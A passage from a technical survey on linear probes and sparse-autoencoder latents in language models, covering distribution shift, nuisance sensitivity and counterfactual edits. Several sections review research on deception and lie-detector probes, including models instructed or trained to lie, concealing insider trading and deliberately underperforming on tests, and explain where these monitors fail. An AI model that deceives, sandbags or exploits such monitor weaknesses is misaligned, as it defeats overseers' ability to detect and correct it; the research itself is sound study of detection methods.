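A small calculation shows how much the choice of test data matters. The simple probe in the earlier example learned the score $T + 0.8N$, where $T$ is 1 for sarcasm and $N$ is 1 for an exclamation mark. In its training data, 90% of sarcastic sentences and 10% of sincere ones had exclamation marks. The table gives the AUROC of this probe and two others, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 in every score. "Unlinked" means that half of each class has exclamation marks, and "reversed" means that 10% of the sarcastic sentences and 90% of the sincere ones do.

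| Score | Cue intact | Cue unlinked | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ (sarcasm only) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $T + 0.8N$ | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.806 |
| $N$ (punctuation only) | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Suppose the training sentences came from restaurant reviews and the test sentences come from political tweets punctuated in the same way. The topics and vocabulary are new, so good performance would rule out reliance on memorised phrases. But the punctuation cue is still present, and the mixed probe scores 0.998, so this shift can't test whether the probe relies on punctuation.

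Reversing the cue reveals more than breaking its link to the label. Unlike an AUROC near 0.5, one far below 0.5 means the probe still separates the two classes but ranks them in the wrong order, as one would expect from a cue whose relation to the label has flipped. Even in the hardest test, though, the mixed probe scores 0.806, which many people would accept as decent transfer.

### Dense probes and latents on eight shifted datasets

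Kantamneni and colleagues made or borrowed shifted test data for eight of their classification tasks. For the tasks on grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing "extreme" versions. For three others, they changed the language of the prompts. The last three were about historical figures, and they altered the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters. They trained a dense probe (logistic regression on the activations) and a probe on latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, using the ordinary data, then tested both on 300 shifted examples per task. The dense probe usually generalized better, as it did in the harmful-intent study.

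The SAE probes' losses were likely due either to latents for spurious cues or to latents that were relevant but too narrow to work on the shifted data. To test for spurious latents, the researchers took the eight latents that best separated the classes, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and then dropped the least relevant latents. This raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the SAE probes had lost, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem.

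One of these tasks was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to stand for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on their French translations. The latent also fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any of its translations into 15 languages, and it didn't fire on the French one at all.

Here the dictionary latent was narrower than its description. With the same model and dictionary, a researcher searching with English sentences would have found an excellent match for living rooms, while one searching with French sentences might have found none. If a dense probe trained on English handles the French sentences better than the latent does, the activations must contain something that the two languages share. That could be a single variable for living rooms that the dictionary lacks, or a combination of features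 for homes, rooms and furniture. Testing latents on several languages would at least show whether other latents cover the French phrase. If they do, the dictionary splits the concept by language.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Some of the best-known failures under shift involve probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers hoped these probes would work as lie detectors, showing what a model believes even when its output is false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. It was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and it was trained almost entirely on affirmative statements. Its accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts, a topic absent from its training data, but fell to 37–41% when the facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

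They then added the affirmative facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training set but not much beyond it.

They suggested, among other things, that a probe might detect statements that are true and contain no negation. Such a probe would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time, because about half of them were false. The lower accuracy of 37% suggests that the probe detects something that partly reverses under negation.

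Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a direction that does this. They described the activation for a statement as approximately

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ has the same meaning in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

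If a probe takes the difference between the average true and false activations, and sees only affirmative statements, its weights are proportional to $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, truth moves the activation along $t_G - t_P$, so the probe's score changes in proportion to

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2.$$

When the two directions have the same length, the probe's score does not indicate whether a negated statement is true. When $t_P$ is longer, the probe tends to score false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$, which separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98 in Llama 3 8B. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data. So the narrow training set caused the failure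 on negation, at least in the models that Bürger and colleagues studied, because the activations contained a more general direction that affirmative statements alone could not isolate.

Whether a probe generalizes also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The kind of probe made little difference in the larger models, so they attributed the failures to inconsistent representations of truth in the weaker models.

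That threshold is low, because an AUROC over 0.5 requires only that $t_G$ be longer than $t_P$ in the equation above. An AUROC below 0.5 doesn't mean that $t_G$ is absent. But Bao and colleagues also found that true and false statements hardly separated in Llama 2 7B, except on Spanish translations. This supports the idea that the smaller model represents truth less consistently. It is also compatible with the explanation from narrow training data, because the same affirmative statements can be enough to find a general direction in one model and not in another.

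### Deception probes and the instructions behind them

Deception is harder to label than truth. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes is false, so the researcher has to know what the model believes. The common shortcut is to ask the model questions it can answer and instruct it to be honest or to deceive. The instruction then predicts the label, which gives the probe a strong cue.

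In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained only to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. Each training example puts one of these instructions before the opening of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The same opening appears with both instructions. The researchers trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance on other deception datasets, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

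These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and in Gemma they tried only three layers. But if all the probes detected a common variable for deception, the wording of the instructions should have mattered much less. Natarajan and colleagues take the result to mean that the probes detect different kinds of intent to deceive. The probes may also have learned other features that changed with the wording, such as the role the model was asked to play.

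On ten deception datasets, a probe trained with generic instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, with instructions aimed at a particular kind of deception, raised the mean to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results, but the choices weren't pure luck. The best of 16 probes on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

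Yet probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The labels were decodable on almost every dataset, but a direction that worked on one often worked poorly on another.

In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson ordered to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about faulty software truthfully, but the generic probe wrongly flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

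### Eight lie detectors tested on role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that kind of cue directly. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions in two ways, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. There were 15 characters and 8,916 answers in all. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant, whatever the character was supposed to believe.

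The researchers first kept each answer with the prompt that had produced it. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested did well, though none had been trained on these characters or questions. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. When the researchers removed this cue by putting the true and false answers after the same character prompt, several probes fell below chance.

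The shared prompt also changed two other things. For a model playing a flat-earther, the true answer is less likely than the false one, and it goes against the instructions. The researchers therefore built three further tests, each of which reversed the usual relation between truth and one suspected cue:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
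- Character's belief: the prompt gives the character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, without telling the model to express it.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the right answer comes in round ones. For "What is 7 + 6?", the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers trained. A higher score means the probe more often ranked true answers above false ones.

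| What the training data contrasted | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
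| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe but one scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception, which isn't in the table, scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the test of the character's belief. Most of the earlier probes ranked a correct sum in the wrong brackets below an incorrect sum in the right brackets. This is strong evidence that they had learned something other than truth.

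It is less clear whether that something is compliance in general. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score in the table, at 0.032, but it scored 0.901 with the shared character prompt, where true answers also went against the instructions. The probe may be much more sensitive to mismatched brackets than to out-of-character answers.

The new probe is also a linear classifier. Its training set contained true and false statements, plus questions that the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so the true answer was unlikely and went against the instructions. Its success on the likelihood and compliance tests is therefore not surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The score of 0.976 under the shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters of this kind. It also shows that the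 model's activations contained a direction that transferred, even though the earlier probes had failed.

### Failures that better training can repair

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026; not the Kumar of the wide-margin lemma) trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models were told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On held-out questions, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, robot and poet. For the largest model, the mean AUROC dropped to 0.485.

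Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean on the other four to 0.983 in the largest model and 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the collapse. However, the 0.485 and the 0.983 come from different layers. At the layer that produced 0.983, the probe trained without the extra styles averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, so the extra styles added about 0.06 and most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Whether the training data or the choice of layer explains the collapse, the score of 0.485 was not evidence that the model lacked the information.

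Other shifts caused larger failures. In the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on a benchmark of answers that contradict the model's beliefs. A probe trained on the benchmark itself scored 1.00.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), by Yoo and Skapars, investigates why a probe can fail on new datasets. They trained a probe for deception in role-play on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under direct questioning, 0.706 when it wrote a report that hid the trading, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test. They then broke the role-play activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100.

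For each new dataset, they searched for the components on which a probe would transfer best, but still set the probe's weights using only role-play data. With just 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on deliberate underperformance, close to what a probe trained on the new data could achieve. The role-play data was therefore enough to set useful weights on those components. The full probe did worse because it also put weight on components that predicted deception only in role-play.

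The search used labels from the new datasets, so these scores are upper bounds on transfer. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without new data. They had a language model read the examples at the two ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over. The 19 components it rated highest gave 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help.

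A probe can also score poorly because the test data don't preserve the concept. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A truth probe that classifies such a statement as true is not wrong about truth, but it fails to detect the deception. Labels can also be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models that other researchers had trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a lie detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right.

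### What a probe can pass without tracking the concept

In Kumar's study, the models gave the correct answer despite an instruction to lie in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe detected these failed lies as well as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model. It was therefore detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention that the instruction produced, rather than false answers. All the style tests kept that instruction. The probe's score of 0.983 on new styles shows that it could recognise the instruction when the style changed, but not whether it would recognise a lie that the model had not been instructed to tell.

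Cooney and colleagues tested lies of that sort using models that had learned to lie through training instead of from a prompt. Their detectors got better at detecting prompted lies as model capability increased across 31 models, but all the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained liars. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the method for verifying beliefs favoured models that revealed them in their reasoning.

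Testing a probe for several cues doesn't guarantee that those are the only cues it could be using. In Gemma 4, the probe based on the question "Did you lie?" scored nearly 1 on all three of the cue tests by von Klinski and colleagues, but it scored 0.171 when the true and false answers came under the same character prompt. They infer that there are more cues to find.

A probe that combines features can also pass an OOD test, because the features may all transfer to the new data. For example, the earlier probe that adds up five harmful topics keeps an AUROC of 1 on prompts in another style or language, as long as the prompts cover the same five topics and the model still recognises them. If 30% of the harmful prompts concern a sixth topic, the AUROC falls to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, while a general variable for harm would still give 1. So an OOD test can distinguish a combination of features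 from a single variable only if it changes the mix of features in the prompts.

Bürger and colleagues ran a test of this kind for truth. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, and logistic regression was right 94.6% of the time on average. A probe that relied on a sum of topic-specific features should have failed on the sixth topic. Such features do exist. When the researchers removed the directions $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics.

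Even this does not rule out other properties that apply across topics. Levinstein and Herrmann list some that a truth probe might detect instead, such as being commonly believed, being socially acceptable to assert, or being true and easy to verify online. Testing the probe on well-known misconceptions can separate truth from common belief. But no labelled test set can separate "true" from "true and verifiable", because someone has to verify a statement before labelling it.

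## Edits that change a correlated attribute and leave the concept alone

Editing a text lets a researcher change one attribute at a time, whereas moving a probe to a new dataset usually changes several. To test a sarcasm probe, for example, a researcher can add an exclamation mark to a sincere sentence and run both versions through the model. If the probe's score rises, the exclamation mark caused the rise. A probe's nuisance sensitivity is how far its score moves when a correlated attribute (the nuisance) changes and the concept doesn't. Klein measured it for many probes with nearly the same AUROC and found that it varied widely.

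### Discriminant evidence

Psychologists had the same problem with ability tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both convergent evidence, which is agreement with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of strong agreement with measures of traits from which the test should differ.

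Their classic example of a failed test is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness, even ones that used a different kind of task. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

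Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls the unwanted part of a score construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a history test partly measures reading if its questions are too hard to read. On this view, convergent evidence supports an interpretation of a score only to the extent that discriminant evidence counts against rival interpretations.

A high held-out AUROC is convergent evidence because it shows that the score agrees with the labels. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't depend on the nuisance attribute when the concept is held fixed. For example, among reviews that describe equally good service, a service score shouldn't depend on the food. Across all reviews, even a perfect service score will correlate with food if restaurants with good food also tend to have good service.

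Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a strong effect of this kind in probes that contrast prompts announcing an evaluation with prompts that don't. Changing the announcement while keeping the task text fixed could reverse the trend in the probe's score as model size increased. The choice of model accounted for only a small share of the variance in the scores.

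### Three measures of dependence on a nuisance

Klein labels each text with a concept $T$ and a nuisance $N$, both 0 or 1, and measures how a probe's score $s$ depends on $N$ in three ways. The first, leakage, compares only texts of the same class:

$$\text{Leak} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \left|\,\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T = t) - 0.5\,\right|.$$

The AUROC in this formula is the probability that a text with the nuisance attribute scores higher than a text of the same class without it. Leakage ranges from 0 to 0.5.

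The conflict score is the probe's AUROC for the concept $T$ on only the texts where $T$ and the correlated attribute $N$ differ, such as sarcastic sentences without exclamation marks and sincere ones with them. It is useful as a stress test but doesn't measure validity, because a probe that outputs $-N$ would score a perfect 1 while ignoring the concept completely.

The third measure uses the edits:

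$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in } s \text{ when an edit flips } N}{\text{average } s \text{ for } T = 1 \;-\; \text{average } s \text{ for } T = 0}.$$

The denominator is the class gap, measured on texts in which the concept and the nuisance are unrelated. The change is positive if the score moves towards the class correlated with the new value of $N$ in training. A shift of 1 means editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the class would.

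Take the earlier score $T + 0.5N$. If half of each class has exclamation marks, the sarcastic sentences average 1.25 and the sincere ones 0.25, so the class gap is 1. Adding an exclamation mark raises the score by 0.5, which gives a shift of 0.5. The other two measures are less informative here:

| Score, without noise | Leakage | Conflict score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T + 0.01N$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
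| $T + 0.5N$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $T + 1.5N$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Leakage is at its maximum even if the probe's score depends only slightly on the nuisance, and the conflict score changes only when the nuisance outweighs the concept. Noise makes both measures more gradual in practice, but only the shift directly measures how far the nuisance moves the probe's score.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If four edits change a score by 3, 2, 2 and −1 and the class gap is 4, the shift is 1.5/4, or 0.375. Klein therefore also reports the average absolute change divided by the class gap, which is 2/4, or 0.5, in this example.

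### Making and checking the edits

Klein formed four concept-nuisance pairs from three datasets. The last column gives the number of edits that passed all the checks.

| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation ("not", "never") | 834 of 1,427 |
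| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person ("I", "my") | 736 of 1,083 |

Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset. A language model made the others, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails" or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Two AI judges then compared the versions in random order, without knowing which one had been edited or what the edit was meant to change. An edit counted only if both judges found that it kept the concept intact, made no other major change to the meaning and didn't reduce fluency. For the Amazon reviews, a word list was used to check whether the nuisance had changed, and the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong in both versions.

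The restaurant reviews had human labels, which were used to check the judges. Together, the two judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the intended attribute, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. They also rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, both judges passed a reversed opinion at most 8% of the time and a stronger or weaker opinion at most 18% of the time.

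Klein also tried pairs with toxicity as the concept and a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges rejected most of those edits because swapping the group often changes the claim in the comment. For example, "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" becomes a different accusation if the couple is straight. Klein reports this setting only in an appendix.

Even a correct edit can change a score just because the text is different. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give an example using 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with harmless edits that change a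 similar share of the text.

Klein's placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap in either direction. These edits were smaller than the restaurant rewrites, so the two aren't fully comparable. Random sensitivity to wording also tends to cancel out in a signed average, which makes $\text{CF}_N$ less vulnerable to it than a count of changed answers.

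### Equal AUROC, unequal sensitivity

Klein used the chat versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Klein averaged each text's activations over its tokens and trained ten kinds of linear probe at each of seven layers, for a total of 70 standard probes per setting. One kind used the difference between the class averages, five used logistic regression with different weight penalties, and four used partial least squares, which builds a score from a few directions that vary with the label. Klein fitted each probe on three samples of 2,000 texts.

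Klein set the training correlation $\rho$ to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, where $\rho$ is both the share of positive examples that have the nuisance attribute and the share of negative examples that lack it. A value of 0.9 is realistic for the biographies, since 85% of the surgeons in the data are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

The table gives the shifts at $\rho = 0.9$ for probes statistically equivalent to the best one, meaning that a 90% confidence interval put their AUROC within 0.01 of the best probe's.

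| Concept and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score of the most sensitive of these Qwen service probes 83% of the way from one class to the other. On reviews where food and service conflicted, some Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC did worse than guessing, scoring as low as 0.44. Only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes met the strict equivalence test on restaurants, compared with more than 60 in each model on the biographies.

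Probes with a higher AUROC didn't reliably shift less. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Edits to the concept, which provide convergent evidence, didn't show which probes would shift less either. When the service changed, every competitive restaurant probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as it should, but the same probes' response to food, the discriminant evidence, ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

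The two Amazon settings show that training data can make a probe depend on an attribute that ordinary language wouldn't link to sentiment. In natural reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, but first person is about equally common in both. With the same artificial correlation of 0.9, the median shift was larger for first person (0.12–0.17) than for negation (0.05–0.06). Subtracting the shifts that remained with unrelated training data narrows the gap to 0.11–0.16 for first person and 0.09–0.11 for negation, so the probes still depended on first person at least as much as on negation.

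With $\rho = 0.5$, most of the directional effect disappeared. Shifts for the best probes were within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon settings, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen on restaurants. The model and its activations had not changed, so a large shift at $\rho = 0.9$ is evidence about the probe's training and does not show that the model fails to distinguish being a surgeon from being a man.

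The restaurant probes still reacted to food in individual reviews. Qwen's median absolute change was 0.25, although the signed shift was only 0.07. This was partly because the service and food directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. For difference-of-averages probes trained on balanced data, this overlap predicted the food sensitivity with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression probes showed much less of this sensitivity.

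### Using nuisance labels to get a better probe

Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can make probes less sensitive to it without writing any edits. Klein tried choosing the probe with the best conflict score on separate development data, instead of the one with the best AUROC. Klein also trained 35 more probes per setting after erasing the nuisance. For each class, Klein computed the average activation with and without the nuisance, removed the direction of the difference, and fit logistic regression on what was left.

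The shifts below are for $\rho = 0.9$, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Concept and nuisance | Best AUROC | Best conflict score | Best conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

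The average AUROC loss was at most 0.012 without the erased probes and 0.007 with them. Choosing the probe with the least leakage worked less well and slightly worsened the shift for negation. Erasing didn't fully solve the problem on restaurants, where Qwen's shift was still 0.34.

A contaminated probe also affects a dictionary search for the latent closest in direction to the probe's weights. Suppose the service direction $T$ and the food direction $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the probe has learned $T + 0.8N$. Its weights then have a cosine of only 0.78 with $T$ and 0.62 with $N$. A perfect service latent would still be the closest match, but it would look mediocre, and a researcher with a strict threshold might report finding no service latent.

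### Predicting the activation from several attributes

An ordinary probe predicts an attribute from the activation. Neuroscientists also work in the other direction, and Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, recommended that researchers do the same with artificial networks. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, built an encoding probe on this idea. It is a linear regression that predicts every coordinate of the activation from several attributes at once. Its error is the unexplained variance,

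$$\text{UV} = \frac{\text{squared error of the prediction}}{\text{total squared variation of the activations}}.$$

To measure what one attribute contributes beyond the others, researchers fit a regression with all the attributes, remove that one, refit, and see how much the unexplained variance (UV) rises.

Suppose sarcasm and exclamation marks each occur in half of the sentences, are both present or both absent in 90% of them, and the model represents only the exclamation marks. An ordinary probe would predict sarcasm with an AUROC of 0.9. In the encoding probe, removing sarcasm would leave UV at 0, since the exclamation marks already explain the activation. Removing the exclamation marks would raise UV to 0.36, because the two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and sarcasm alone explains $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of the variance. If the model represented both equally strongly along perpendicular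 directions, removing either would raise UV by 0.18.

Shen and colleagues found that predicting attributes from activations, as an ordinary probe does, gave very different results from predicting activations from attributes. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy at its best layer, and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet phonetic features contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. In a version trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still predict speech sounds from the top layers, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there.

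They also addressed the problem behind the part-of-speech control tasks, where a probe can get grammar right by recognising words. In BERT, a text model, removing grammatical features raised UV even when the regression still had an embedding of each word. This suggests that the model represents grammar beyond word identity. A better stand-in for word identity would make the evidence stronger. A linear map may not recover everything about a word from a 100-number embedding, and the grammatical labels could be supplying some of the missing information.

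The size of a contribution depends on how many numbers describe the attribute. When the researchers cut the word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25, the embeddings' measured contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. Comparing one attribute across models is therefore safer than ranking different attributes within a model.

A model may have a variable for the attribute even if that variable contributes very little to the activation. A small contribution can help explain why an SAE's dictionary has no feature for the attribute, since SAE training gives little reward for learning such a variable.

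### The same tests for dictionary latents

Klein didn't test SAE latents, so we can't tell from that study whether SAE latents are less sensitive to nuisances than dense probes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used related edits to test latents that seem to respond to reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent, typically words like "Wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became active.

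For the remaining latents, a language model wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning so that it did not activate them. No latent met all the criteria for tracking reasoning. This test is stricter than Klein's, because a search for counterexamples can rule out a latent that behaves well on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity is part of the reason no latent passed. Reasoning takes many forms, each of which would need several small entries in the dictionary, while a recurring word needs only one.

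In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared probes and SAEs on generated sentences with known sentiment, topic, tense and voice. They made pairs of concepts increasingly correlated in the training data. The probes tracked the true concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5. Above that they got worse, but they still did better than the SAEs up to 0.9. Most SAE latents responded to only one concept, but fully capturing a concept generally took about ten latents, which fits the explanation that SAEs scatter a concept across several latents.

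Mueller and colleagues' probes were stable up to a correlation of 0.5, while Klein's best Qwen restaurant probes had already shifted by 0.15 to 0.54 at a $\rho$ of 0.7, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.4. These results are compatible because Mueller and colleagues measured each score's correlation with the true concept, which can stay high even when a nuisance attribute moves the score.

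SAEBench includes a test that removes a correlated attribute, but Chanin found it unreliable. The test trains a probe on biased data, such as a dataset in which every doctor is male, then removes the SAE latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Some SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, and on artificial data with known features, the score could correlate negatively with the SAE's true quality.

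### Nuisances that nobody named

A service probe that ignores food may still respond to something that nobody edited, such as price or the length of the review.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for cues without naming them, using an image-recognition network and 148 kinds of object. For example, they trained a probe for horses and collected photos without horses that it misclassified as photos of horses. They then trained a second probe to tell these from other photos without horses. Probes of this second kind, trained without any examples of their object, detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62. Cues that accompany the object could therefore account for about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over guessing.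 Some of those cues may be part of the concept, though, as having four legs may be for horses.

Deciding what counts as a nuisance can be just as hard in text. Messick's example is the ability to communicate mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader notion of "mathematical power". Negation is similar because people use it to express dislike. Even with unrelated training data, the Amazon scores changed slightly when an edit removed a negation, perhaps because "bad" is harsher than "not good". Two more AI readers judged that 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. One of these edits changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary".

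A probe can also pass all of these tests when the model has no single variable for the concept. Suppose a sarcasm probe adds a feature for praise to a feature for bad news. Adding an exclamation mark changes neither feature, so the score stays the same. Changing "Lovely, another flat tyre" to "Lovely, another sunny day" removes the bad news and lowers the score, as would happen if the probe read a sarcasm variable. The probe fails only on sentences that combine praise and bad news without sarcasm, such as "The nurse was lovely when I broke my arm". To write such a test sentence, a researcher must already suspect which features the probe combines.

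## Experiments where the right answer is known

When a dense probe and a dictionary disagree about harmful intent, nobody can look up which is right. Some researchers therefore study a concept with an objective answer, such as the first letter of a word. They know the correct label for every word but still have to find out how the model stores it. Others build artificial activations from a list of features they chose themselves, so they know every variable in the vector and can say for certain whether the dictionary lacks one.

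### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling in Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts give a few solved examples and end with a phrase such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. They trained a dense probe for each letter on activations from the word itself, using 80% of the data, and tested it on the rest. Then they searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for matching latents. For each letter, one or two latents stood out as similar to the probe, but no dictionary's latents classified the letters as well as the probes did.

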